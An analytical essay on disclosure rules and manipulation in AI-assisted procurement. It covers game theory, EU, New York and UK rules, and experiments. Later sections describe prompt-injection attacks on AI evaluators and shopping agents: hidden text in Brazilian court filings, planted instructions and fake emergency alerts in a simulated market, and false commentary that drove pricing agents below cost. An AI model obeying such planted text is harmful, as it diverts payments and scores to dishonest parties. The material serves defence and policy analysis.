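*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) describes how one player can steer another with true statements, without relying on probabilities. Two players, A and B, take turns choosing between two options. A doesn't trust any prediction of what B will do, so A judges each option by its guaranteed payoff, the worst result still possible after choosing it. B knows this and can make true, binding statements about its own future moves. Each statement removes some possibilities from A's calculation.

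In their simplest example, each player moves once. In procurement terms, suppose the utility (A) has bought its pumps from Northway (B) and must choose between a ten-year service plan and a yearly one. Northway then decides whether to staff the plan thinly or well. With thin staffing, the ten-year plan is worth 0 to the utility and the yearly plan is worth 1. With good staffing, they are worth 2 and 3. Northway earns more by staffing either plan well, making 3 from the ten-year plan and 2 from the yearly one.

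If Northway says nothing, the utility compares the two worst cases, 0 and 1, and picks the yearly plan. Northway staffs it well, and the utility gets 3. Now suppose Northway first makes a binding promise: "If you choose the ten-year plan, we will staff it well."

| Plan | Guarantee before the promise | Guarantee after the promise | What the utility would actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year | 0 | 2 | 2 |
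| Yearly | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The utility switches to the ten-year plan. This raises its guaranteed payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers its actual payoff from 3 to 2, while Northway's actual payoff rises from 2 to 3. Northway told the truth, kept its promise, and promised only what it would have done anyway, but it didn't disclose that it would have staffed the yearly plan well too. If it had, the utility would have compared 2 with 3 and kept the yearly plan.

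The scepticism that protects buyers in Grossman's market makes things worse here. The apple seller always wants buyers to think better of the box, but Northway wants the utility to think badly of the yearly plan, one of its two options. A utility that assumes the worst about anything unsaid will wrongly assume that Northway would staff that plan thinly, which benefits Northway.

The trick doesn't always work. Suppose Northway would rather staff the ten-year plan thinly, which would give the utility 0. If Northway truthfully announces this, it removes the better possibility and leaves the guarantee at 0, so the utility stays with the yearly plan. Northway could still win the ten-year plan by promising good staffing, but it would have to keep a promise that costs it money.

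### The theorem and its proof

For longer games, Artemov and Prud'homme define a path as a sequence of moves from the start of the game to one of its endings. Suppose B reveals its own moves along a path. The path is possible if, at every point where A has to choose, following it gives A a strictly higher guarantee than leaving it. An outcome is inducible if a possible path ends there.

The theorem covers games in which each player makes n choices between two options. Such a game is 2n moves deep and has 4^n endings, and B can bring about any inducible outcome with at most n true disclosures. If each player makes ten choices, the game has 1,048,576 endings, and B needs at most ten disclosures to reach any inducible one.

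To prove this, take a possible path and let B reveal the moves it will make along it. The disclosures are true, so A can rule out every ending that conflicts with them. By the definition of a possible path, A now has a higher guarantee from staying on the path than from leaving it at every point where A has to choose, so A stays. B stays too, because its statements were binding. B makes at most n moves along the path, so it needs at most n disclosures.

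The proof relies mostly on the definition. The theorem limits how much B has to disclose, but it doesn't show that many outcomes are inducible or that B will like any of them. In one of the paper's examples, a two-choice game has 16 endings with payoffs to A from 0 to 15, and only the endings worth 10, 11, 14 and 15 are inducible.

A can guarantee itself 10 in that game without any disclosures, so B can't push A below 10. In general, true statements about B's moves can't lower A's guarantee, because they can rule out bad possibilities but can't add any. B can therefore reduce A's payoff by at most the amount A would have received above its original guarantee. In the service example, this was still a third of the utility's payoff.

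### How much of this applies to real buyers

The model is pure theory, and nobody has yet tested it on AI agents or procurement officers. Its strongest assumption is that A ignores B's incentives. If the utility knew Northway's profits under each plan, it could work out that Northway would staff both well, and it would learn nothing new from the promise.

A buyer less cautious than A can also be misled. If the utility instead weighs the possibilities by how likely they seem, it will still switch to the ten-year plan when it thinks Northway is more likely than not to staff the yearly plan thinly. Many procurement rules also make buyers behave much like A. An evaluator who may give credit only for binding commitments has to score the ten-year plan on Northway's promise and the yearly plan on its minimum terms, whatever the evaluator expects.

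B also has to know A's payoffs and how A decides. That is a lot to know about a private buyer, but a public body that publishes its scoring formula reveals much of it. If the buyer's agent runs on a widely available model, a seller can also test promises on a copy before making them.

Finding the best path may also be hard. The number of candidate paths grows exponentially with the length of the game, and Artemov and Prud'homme leave finding an efficient method to future work. This difficulty protects buyers mainly in long games. A computer can search a million endings, so a game in which the buyer and seller make ten choices each is probably not long enough to stop a determined seller, at least when the seller can write down the whole game in advance, which is rarely possible in real negotiations.

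### What a disclosure rule has to control besides truth

A rule that asks for "relevant trials" lets Northway choose which trials are relevant. A better rule would require every trial, along with a signed statement of how many there were, so that the utility can tell whether any are missing. The duty should fall on the firm, because its agent may know only what the firm has shown it. In the service example, a seller who makes a promise about one plan should also have to state its intentions for the plans it doesn't want the buyer to choose.

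Complete information doesn't guarantee a better deal. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compared AI agents with different amounts of information in simulated markets. In trading, full disclosure lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains but raised GPT-6 Luna's. In bargaining, it led Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 to propose more balanced offers, but the final outcomes were substantially less balanced. A regulator would therefore need to test a disclosure rule on the models that buyers use.

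**Timing.** If Northway reveals its plans for the yearly contract a week after the utility has signed the ten-year one, the disclosure is complete but too late to help. Delay can also be deliberate. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes situations in which the sender does best by withholding information until the receiver's belief reaches a certain level, then releasing it at random to prolong the behaviour the sender wants. A tender can prevent much of this by setting one deadline for all disclosures, before anyone scores a bid.

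The buyer can limit the seller's choice of tests by specifying the test, or at least by requiring sellers to register each one before running it and report all the results, as medical journals do. The buyer can also demand stronger evidence. If the buyer in the earlier example insists on 75% confidence, the seller's best test passes only 10 bad products along with the 30 good ones, and the buyer earns $20 instead of nothing. But the buyer must then stick to the rule and reject a product that is 60% likely to be good, even though buying it would be profitable. A public body with published rules may find this easier than a private firm.

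A regulator could also penalise sellers for misleading buyers, even with true statements. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a sender who faces one penalty for departing from the literal truth and another for leaving the reader with a false belief. If only the first penalty exists, raising it reduces exaggeration but leaves the reader no better informed, because the reader was already discounting the exaggeration. If both exist, raising the penalty for deception makes reports more informative, but raising the penalty for lying makes them less informative. Language is imperfect, and a strict penalty for lying pushes the sender towards the prescribed wording even where it describes a complicated situation badly.

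This result depends on the reader correctly discounting predictable exaggeration. A penalty for deception is also harder to enforce, because a court must establish what the buyer came to believe and why. That may be easier when the buyer is an AI system. The utility could rerun its ranking AI on Northway's bid with all seven trials included and compare the new reliability score with the old one.

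## Disclosure rules and their measured effects

A disclosure rule would catch Northway's omission of five bad trials only if it named the facts to be disclosed, set a deadline and specified who must answer. Most rules that now apply to AI agents require much less, often only a notice that an AI is involved. That notice is one of four duties that a lawmaker or buyer could impose, and each duty needs a different kind of check.

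| Duty | Who tells whom | When | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that an AI is acting | The agent's developer or user tells the counterparty | In the first message | Make test purchases and look for the notice |
| Say for whom it acts and with what interest | The user tells the counterparty who the principal is, and the agent's supplier tells the principal about any commission | Before the first offer | Compare the answer with company registers and payment records |
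| Reveal facts about the product or bid | The seller tells the buyer | By one deadline for all bidders | Ask the test sites for their own records |
| Reveal the agent's capabilities and test results | The developer tells the firm that buys the agent | Before the purchase and after every change of model | Rerun the tests |

The first duty would have changed almost nothing in the pump tender, because both bidders used AI and the utility could have guessed that. The second would have exposed the shell company behind the $5 million bid if an official had looked up its owner. The third duty covers Northway's claims about its pumps.

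Requiring a firm to disclose which model its agent uses can backfire if the information goes to the wrong party. Liang and Xu found that weak models are more likely to accept loss-making contracts, so if a buyer has to tell every supplier which model it uses, suppliers can judge how hard to bargain. It makes more sense for the developer to tell the firm that buys the agent, and perhaps an auditor, but not the firm's counterparties.

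### What the law requires in late 2026

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, a company that develops an AI system meant to interact directly with people must build it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction starts. The developer can omit the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The article also requires developers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, and those who publish deepfakes to label them.

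These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although a last-minute amendment delayed other parts of the Act. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Another law firm, COBALT, notes that the European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 to go with a voluntary code on marking AI content. Usercentrics, a compliance software vendor, describes a four-month grace period for the marking duty, which would have ended on 2 December 2026.

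Article 50 protects people who deal with AI, but in markets software increasingly deals with other software. If a European supplier's sales manager bargains with an agent from Pactum, Pactum must ensure the manager knows the agent is an AI. If the supplier uses its own agent instead, no person is interacting with Pactum's system, and the duty probably doesn't apply. The notice also doesn't have to identify the agent's principal or disclose who pays for it. The postponed high-risk rules would require developers to tell their customers how accurate a system is, but the list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring, does not mention bargaining or scoring tenders.

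New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act comes closest to the second duty, because it requires sellers to tell shoppers something about how they are using information against them. A business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price must print "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" beside the price. The statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, exempts insurers, many financial firms and discounts for existing subscribers. It also lets taxi and ride-hailing companies use trip data to work out a fare.

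The law took effect on 10 November 2025, and the attorney general asked New Yorkers to report companies that failed to comply (Insurance Journal, 2025). A month earlier, a federal judge had dismissed a free-speech challenge by the National Retail Federation (Berg, 2025, *Retailers Lose Bid To Ax NY Algorithmic Pricing Law*). The retailers appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which supports them, lists the appeal as pending.

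The required sentence doesn't show whether the data raised or lowered the price, so a shopper who gets a discount sees the same words as one who pays a surcharge. Enforcement is also weak. The attorney general must first send a letter giving the business time to comply, and can go to court only if the violation continues. A shop that waits for the letter and then complies therefore pays nothing under this law, and one that doesn't comply faces a penalty of at most $1,000 per violation.

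Shoppers will also struggle to report violations, because a shop that omits the required disclosure looks just like one that charges everyone the same price. Detecting a violation takes an experiment. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a San Francisco reporter who changed the location in a web browser and found that the same New York hotel rooms cost less for someone in Phoenix. A regulator could use AI agents to run thousands of such comparisons, though the statute doesn't require it to.

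In June 2026, New York's legislators decided that a label wasn't enough and passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban prices based on personal data. The act would still allow loyalty discounts and would make companies disclose when an algorithm adjusts prices automatically, according to *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* (Godoy, 2026). Smalley reported that by mid-November the governor had not signed it and the New York City Council had passed its own ban by 44 votes to 5. An earlier proposal, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), has not become law either. It would have made sellers that use automated pricing without personal data list the kinds of information that affect their prices, which is far more useful to a buyer than a bare notice.

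None of this helps the water utility, because New York's disclosure law protects only people buying for personal, family or household use.

The United Kingdom's *PPN 017* (February 2025), a procurement policy note for central government departments and their agencies, suggests questions buyers can ask bidders, including whether they used AI to write any part of the bid, whether they checked the results for accuracy, and whether AI is part of the service they are offering. Procurement Pathway's *PPN 017 (PA 2023)*, a civil service page, adds that other public bodies may follow the same approach.

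The questions are optional, and officials are not allowed to score the answers to the sample questions. A bidder therefore loses no points by admitting to AI use and has little reason to lie. Officials can still follow up a "yes" by asking for supporting documents, visiting a site or calling the supplier in for a presentation. A buyer may score other questions about AI if it announces this in the tender documents.

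Northway could satisfy all three sets of rules and still win the tender by describing its two good trials.

### The case for disclosure

The *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supports New York in the retailers' appeal. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, compares the pricing notice to calorie counts on a menu, since both state a plain fact that the business already knows and the customer can't find out alone. A shopper who learns that an algorithm used their data may decide to look elsewhere, and one who doesn't mind can still buy. EPIC also expects the notices to help the public see how common the practice is. It cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 67% of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data, up from 59% in 2019.

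The argument that disclosure preserves choice has some force against a ban, because personalised pricing lowers some people's prices and a ban would remove those offers along with the surcharges. Disclosure also costs a firm very little, since it only has to print a sentence or fill in a form, while an expert might need weeks to inspect its pricing software.

In the United States, a disclosure rule may also be easier to defend in court. EPIC explains that, under a line of cases that began with *Zauderer* in 1985, judges give states wide freedom to require businesses to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. The Chamber of Commerce still argues that New York's notice is unconstitutional compelled speech. Bans may face a harder test. In September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked part of a New York law that barred landlords from setting rents on the recommendation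 of software that coordinates prices. The judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, explains Devlin (2026) in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*. Devlin considers the One Fair Price Act among the laws most exposed to the same reasoning. However, the judge called the decision a "close call", which makes it an unreliable guide to later rulings.

Supporters can also point to the record that a disclosure creates. If Northway's agent claims in a chat that twelve utilities have run the pumps for five years, the firm can later call it a misunderstanding or blame the model. Those excuses are much harder to make if a director has ticked the box in the British form confirming that someone checked the AI's text for accuracy. The utility can then hold Northway to the statement when seeking a penalty. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone reading the disclosure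 at the time, which matters because the experiments on readers had discouraging results.

### Labels, conflicts of interest and silence

The best test of the first duty is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI had written it, some saw a label saying that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

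The message was about politics, and someone spending their own money might react differently. But the result makes sense, because a label gives the reader no reason to think that a particular argument is wrong. There is little evidence that labels protect against misleading claims, though they may still be worth having for other purposes, such as letting a supplier ask for a human negotiator.

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest gives people a good reason to doubt the advice, but it can also make the advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who could look more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned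 more when the estimate was high suggested an average of about $20 if the estimator didn't know how they were paid, and about $24 if the estimator did.

Estimators who knew about the conflict did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the advisers' extra exaggeration. Their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18, and they made less money than estimators who weren't told about the conflict. The paper suggests that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and that they may also feel that disclosing the conflict gives them permission to exaggerate.

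It is unclear how far this result carries over to AI agents. Like many software agents, the coin advisers were strangers with no reputation to lose. An agent trained only on profit could learn to exaggerate to offset buyers' skepticism, without any feeling that disclosure permits it. A simple test would be to give the same sales agent the same product to sell a few hundred times, tell half the buyers about its commission, and compare its claims to the two groups.

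Silence is the problem for the third duty. The unravelling argument in the previous section depends on buyers treating missing facts as bad news. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for more accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses.

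In theory, every sender should report their number unless it is a 1. Senders did report high numbers, but they often hid low ones, and receivers who got no report guessed too high. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2 and report the rest. The right guess when there is no report is then 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 2 overestimates the hidden number by a third. Senders had reason to hide low numbers, since their beliefs about how receivers would guess were accurate on average.

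Receivers became more suspicious when they repeatedly saw the true number after guessing. A water utility rarely gets such feedback. It buys pumps perhaps once a decade, learns about failed seals years later, and may never connect the failure with information missing from the bid. This is a good argument for compulsory product disclosure, because in this experiment a ban on lying did not get senders to reveal bad news.

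### An experiment with a market for lemons

Economists call a bad product that buyers can't tell from a good one a lemon. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental market for AI systems that included lemons, so it serves as a test of the fourth duty. In the experiment, 330 people recruited online each faced 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether a photograph showed skin cancer. For each decision, they could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

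Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones ("lemons") were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A final group, in the market with nine lemons, also saw a rating of each system's training data, which exposed every lemon.

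The second and third columns below follow from that set-up, and the last column gives the measured effect of showing accuracy scores. Participants working alone could expect to be right about 55% of the time.

| Lemons out of ten | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a system picked from those with high scores | Extra correct answers per ten when scores were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
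| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Incomplete disclosure therefore helped a good deal as long as lemons weren't too common. People who faced six lemons and saw scores did about as well as people who faced three and saw no scores. The scores helped people who used AI choose a better system, cutting the odds of picking a lemon by about 90% in the best market and 55% in the worst. They didn't change how often people used AI.

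People were much worse at deciding when to answer alone. In the market with nine lemons, even the systems with high scores were right only about a third of the time on average, so answering alone was the sensible choice. Participants who saw names or scores still delegated about a third of their decisions. With full disclosure, participants delegated too little. They could identify a system that was right 90% of the time but used it for only 57.7% of decisions, so they got almost five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. They still got about three more right in every ten than people who saw no information.

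The experiment tested only how buyers behave. Sellers could not react, prices were fixed, and every score was true. If the vendors of all six lemons in the middle row tuned their products to earn a high score, buyers would learn nothing from the score, and the 65% would fall back to 45%. The participants were also more careful than most customers, because the experimenters excluded anyone who failed a quiz on the instructions.

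The best evidence on how sellers react to disclosure comes from older markets. Erlei and colleagues cite research on restaurants, where prominent hygiene grades improved practices and drew customers to cleaner kitchens. Public report cards in health care also changed patients' choices, but they led some providers to be more selective about whom they treated. AI vendors could similarly report results only for the tasks that suit them, unless the buyer chooses the tasks.

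Public buyers could ask AI vendors to disclose much more. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 5.3% of the provisions dealt with transparency, while 77% were boilerplate. Because the 5.3% is a share of provisions, it doesn't show how many contracts had no transparency clause. The article proposes that vendors supply a standard fact sheet before a state awards or renews a contract. It also warns that states often copy one another's negotiated terms to save time, and omissions would spread the same way.

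### Whether AI readers change the picture

People mostly ignore long disclosures. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to 90 software sellers' websites for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. This is a reason to keep disclosures short when people have to read them. An AI agent can read a 300-page annex for very little money, so a rule could now require all seven of Northway's trial reports in full, where a human evaluator might have wanted one page.

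An AI evaluator could read every word of a disclosure and still make the other mistakes seen in the experiments. The estimators in the coin study knew about the conflict of interest but didn't discount the advice enough, and Jin, Luca and Martin's receivers failed to draw a conclusion when senders disclosed nothing.

All of these experiments used human readers. Tests on AI agents address the question indirectly, and their results are not very encouraging. The less informed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargaining experiments were still slightly trusting, and in *Who Should Know What?* full disclosure lowered one model's trading gains.

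A disclosure rule avoids part of the problem if it doesn't rely on the ranking AI to infer what an omission means. Suppose the utility's form has one box for the number of trials Northway started and another for the number that failed, and any empty box disqualifies the bid. The AI then only has to detect a blank, which ordinary software has done reliably for decades. Northway can still enter a false number, but the false statement would be on record.

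Disclosures written for people may also fail to reach them when an AI agent does the shopping. New York requires wording that the average consumer can easily see and understand, but an agent that compares forty shops may collect the prices and drop the notices. A machine-readable version of the notice, and a duty on the agent's supplier to pass it on, would fix this. The European rules already require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, so there is a precedent for machine-readable disclosure.

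A researcher could run the missing experiment cheaply by taking a few hundred old tenders with known outcomes and giving several AI evaluators three versions of each bid. The first would include all the bad trial results deep in an annex, the second would omit them but state how many trials there were, and the third would omit both. If the evaluators marked down only the first version, they would be finding the bad results when disclosed but failing to suspect them when omitted, and a disclosure rule would have to require the results themselves. However, the annex would also give a dishonest bidder hundreds of pages in which to hide text aimed at the evaluator.

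## Protecting what an AI buyer or evaluator reads

A bidder may try to manipulate an AI evaluator with a planted instruction, an invented credential or a slanted comment about the market. These enter at different points between the upload and the decision, so they need different defences.

### From upload to award

In the pump tender, Northway's bid goes through five steps:

1. **Upload.** Northway submits a PDF containing its offer, certificates and annexes. Invented credentials enter here, in plain sight.
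2. **Extraction.** Software copies the text out of the file. It usually ignores colour, size and position, so a white line on a white page comes out looking like any other line.
3. **Outside material.** The evaluator may look up websites, customer reviews or a market report. Anyone who can edit those sources can add slanted commentary or instructions, even without bidding.
4. **Assembly.** The system combines the utility's instructions and the collected text into one input. The model can't always tell which parts it should obey and which it should only assess.
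5. **Scoring.** The model scores the bid and writes the summary that the officials read.

A product listing follows much the same path, except that a shopping agent may pay within seconds and without anyone's approval.

The second step is easy to check by hand. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, a guide for Brazilian lawyers, Sagin suggests selecting everything in a PDF and pasting it into a plain text editor to reveal any hidden text.

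### Dishonest listings in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested how AI shopping agents respond to dishonest listings. In its simulated market, some agents shopped for customers who wanted, for example, a certain dish at a restaurant with live music, and other agents represented the restaurants. A second version used contractors instead of restaurants.

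Of the paper's six strategies for writing a business's description, one was an honest control. The other five were invented awards and reviews, scare stories about rivals, and two planted instructions. The milder instruction told agents to choose the business whatever else they found. The stronger one was disguised as an emergency alert about the business's competitors.

None of the tactics had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of a possible three payments, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave the dishonest business less than one on average, although Gemini's average reached 1.6 when a restaurant used the emergency alert. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did far worse. Planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business, and invented awards and reviews also swayed the two small models. Qwen3-14B made few payments to the dishonest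 business, but this is not evidence of resistance because it rarely completed any purchase.

These scores are out of date, since every model in the study is older than those in Andon's 2026 vending tests. The gap between models may still matter to a firm that uses a cheap model for small purchases. Microsoft released the market as open-source software, so a buyer can repeat the test on the exact model it plans to use.

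Sellers could also exploit these agents without writing anything false, by answering first or by flooding the search results with listings. The agents chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones. When the search returned a hundred results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Making the agent wait until a deadline and then compare all offers together would remove most of the advantage of answering first.

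### Commentary that contains no instruction

Many defences against planted text look for commands, but Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested an attack that contains none. In their simulated markets, two or three firms each used an AI model to set the price of a product that cost $1.00 to make. With two firms, the ordinary competitive price was about $1.47. Lee and Park changed only what one firm's agent read, for example by adding the sentence "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand."

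The sentence was false, since demand never changed, and the agent already had the figures that determined demand. Yet the sentence led most of the twelve models to cut their prices, some to below cost. Neutral sentences in the same position had much smaller effects. Larger models were not reliably safer. Among four sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, the second smallest reacted most.

Lee and Park compared two defences. One removed the commentary before the agent saw it. The other left it in but limited the agent's price, which could not fall below cost, change by more than 15% in a round, or leave the range from $1.00 to $2.50.

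The table shows their results for four of the models, converted to profit per firm as a percentage of the ordinary competitive profit. Each figure is an average of five runs with two firms.

| Model | No commentary | Gloomy sentence | Sentence removed | Price constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 131% | 3% | 104% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 130% | 0% | 131% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 137% | 79% | 130% | 44% |
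| Gemma-2 9B | 92% | −97% | 118% | 3% |

Removing the sentence restored most or all of the profit. The constraint stopped Gemma's losses but did little for the two GPT models, and with Haiku the result was worse than with no defence. The limits were too loose to help much, since a price falling 15% a round from $1.47 reaches the $1.00 floor in three rounds, and the market ran for 300. Tighter limits would protect the firm better but would also stop it from responding when demand really falls.

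Removal worked so well partly because every comment followed the same label, and the filter only had to delete lines that began with it. In a real report, the false sentence would appear among true ones.

Removal can also discard useful information, as Lee and Park prove. Suppose two market reports contain identical figures, but one adds that the region's largest customer is closing and the other adds that it is expanding. Once the filter deletes these comments, the reports are the same, so no agent, however capable, can price the two situations differently. In the pump tender, the same filter might delete an engineer's warning that the seals wear out faster in hard water. A better filter would keep comments from sources the buyer has reason to trust and send the rest to a person.

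The experiment also leaves the attacker's motive unclear. Among the open models, when the misled agent cut its price, the rival's cut was 83% to 99% as large, so a firm that planted the sentence would lose money too. A large customer, or a firm rich enough to outlast its competitor, would have a better reason to plant it. The sentence works by changing what others expect, as fake orders do in a financial market.

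### Hidden text in Brazilian courts

The best-documented real cases come from Brazil, where many courts use AI to summarise filings and help draft decisions. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, fined two lawyers whose petition contained hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. The fine was 10% of the value of their client's claim, or about R$84,250, which Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* puts at $16,000.

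The wording suggests that the lawyers were targeting their opponent's AI as well as the court's. The text had no effect because the employer never filed a defence. The judge ruled that planting it was enough for a penalty, whether or not any AI read it.

Accounts differ on how the court found the text. Sagin writes that the judge noticed anomalies in the document, whereas Tom's Hardware credits the court's AI. Only the second account would be evidence that automated detection works.

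More cases followed. In June, a judge in Paraíba imposed fines of R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). In September, the Supreme Court's technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin to more than 400 words of hidden argument in an appeal, which the lawyer admitted planting. Zanin denied using AI to prepare votes, so the hidden text may have had no AI reader. He and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine the lawyer R$3,242, according to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*. A week later, Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000, according to Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*.

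These cases show that professionals will plant text even when they risk their careers, but they all concern court filings. None of the accounts describes a confirmed case in a public tender. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen there, because there are fewer chances to catch it. A court filing goes to an opponent who has every reason to examine it, while Calder will probably never see Northway's file.

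### Checks before the AI scores the bid

**Fixed-format bids.** A form with boxes for trial numbers helps to catch omissions, and it can also keep out planted text if it replaces the free-form PDF. Software rejects anything in a number box that isn't a number, which leaves almost nowhere to plant an instruction and keeps slanted commentary out of the score. A false number still gets through, and so does anything typed into a free-text box. The fixed format also puts honest bidders with unusual products at a disadvantage. If a third firm's pump has no seals, a form that asks how often the seals fail gives the firm no way to explain why its design is better. The utility could allow a short written explanation that officials read and the AI does not.

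The simplest way to separate data from instructions is to put the bid between markers and tell the model to treat everything inside them as material to assess. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), guidance for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, includes a ready-made instruction of this kind, which directs the AI to ignore commands in the parties' documents and report any it finds.

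A stronger version also limits what the model can do after reading the bid. One model reads Northway's reliability section and can return only a score and a page reference. Ordinary software with no access to the bid's text then adds up the points. A line planted in the section might still raise that one score, but it can't change the ranking formula or lower Calder's score.

Separation targets commands, so it doesn't stop invented credentials or the gloomy sentence from the pricing experiment. It may also fail against an adaptive adversary, who changes method after learning how a safeguard works. Lee and Park cite earlier research in which such attackers got past the defences being tested. The safeguard places little burden on honest bidders, although a manual full of operating instructions could set off a false alarm.

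When hidden text triggers an alarm, CIJMG's ready-made instruction also has the AI draft a passage condemning the party responsible and setting the maximum fine. This seems to conflict with the same guidance's advice never to let AI decide the merits of a case. The hidden text could also have come from someone other than the bidder, such as a laboratory whose report Northway attached in good faith, so the utility should keep the original file and ask for an explanation before it disqualifies anyone.

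One way to remove hidden text is a filter that deletes invisible characters, file metadata and text that matches its background. CIJMG recommends that the state's courts consider such filters. Another way is to turn each page into an image and read it with character-recognition software, so that the AI gets only what an official could see. Sagin confirms that this method leaves out invisible text, as intended, but adds that few systems rely on it. The utility could also extract the text both ways and flag any page where the results differ.

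Neither method removes false claims or instructions written in ordinary visible text. Both can also damage honest bids. Stripping hidden text can remove the invisible layer that makes many scanned documents searchable, along with the image descriptions that careful authors add for blind readers. Character recognition sometimes misses a decimal point, which could turn a price of $8.0 million into $80 million. The utility can limit this damage by showing each bidder the cleaned text and giving them a day to correct errors.

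### Checking claims against outside registers

Invented credentials pass all three of those checks because they look like real ones. The buyer has to check them against sources outside the bid. Software can check with the issuing body whether a certificate exists and look up each bidder's owner in a company register.

Albania plans to do this on a large scale. In 2025 its government gave Diella, a virtual assistant, the title of minister and a role in public tenders, but by late 2026 much of that role was still a plan. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new procurement model on 17 November (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). He said the state was ready to start building the electronic system, according to the text of his speech on a government page, MIA's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would assemble a file on each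 company from more than 40 public registers. Rama described it as still preparing to oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, though people will continue to make the decisions.

The start date is uncertain. The economy minister's target for using AI in procurement is autumn of the following year, according to MIA's undated government page *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* suggests a start this autumn. Rama's November speech makes the later date more likely. Diella is therefore not yet evidence of whether an AI can judge tenders honestly.

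Register checks could save honest bidders money, since Rama promises that firms will no longer have to collect paperwork for each bid. But a foreign or newly founded firm may be missing from the registers, and an out-of-date entry could exclude a qualified bidder. Bidders need a quick way to see and correct their files.

No register lists how long twelve utilities have run a particular pump, so Northway's false record would pass unless someone telephoned the utilities. For claims like that, a deposit that the seller can lose may work better. Registers also offer no protection against the people who run the system, who may be able to change the evaluator's instructions directly instead of hiding text in a bid. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relays a report by investigative journalists that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders, though the investigation alone doesn't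 prove wrongdoing.

### A second evaluator and human review

A second evaluator helps only if it fails on different bids from the first. Suppose a line planted in a bid fools each of two AI models one time in five. It fools both only one time in 25 if their failures are independent, but still one time in five if they share the same weakness.

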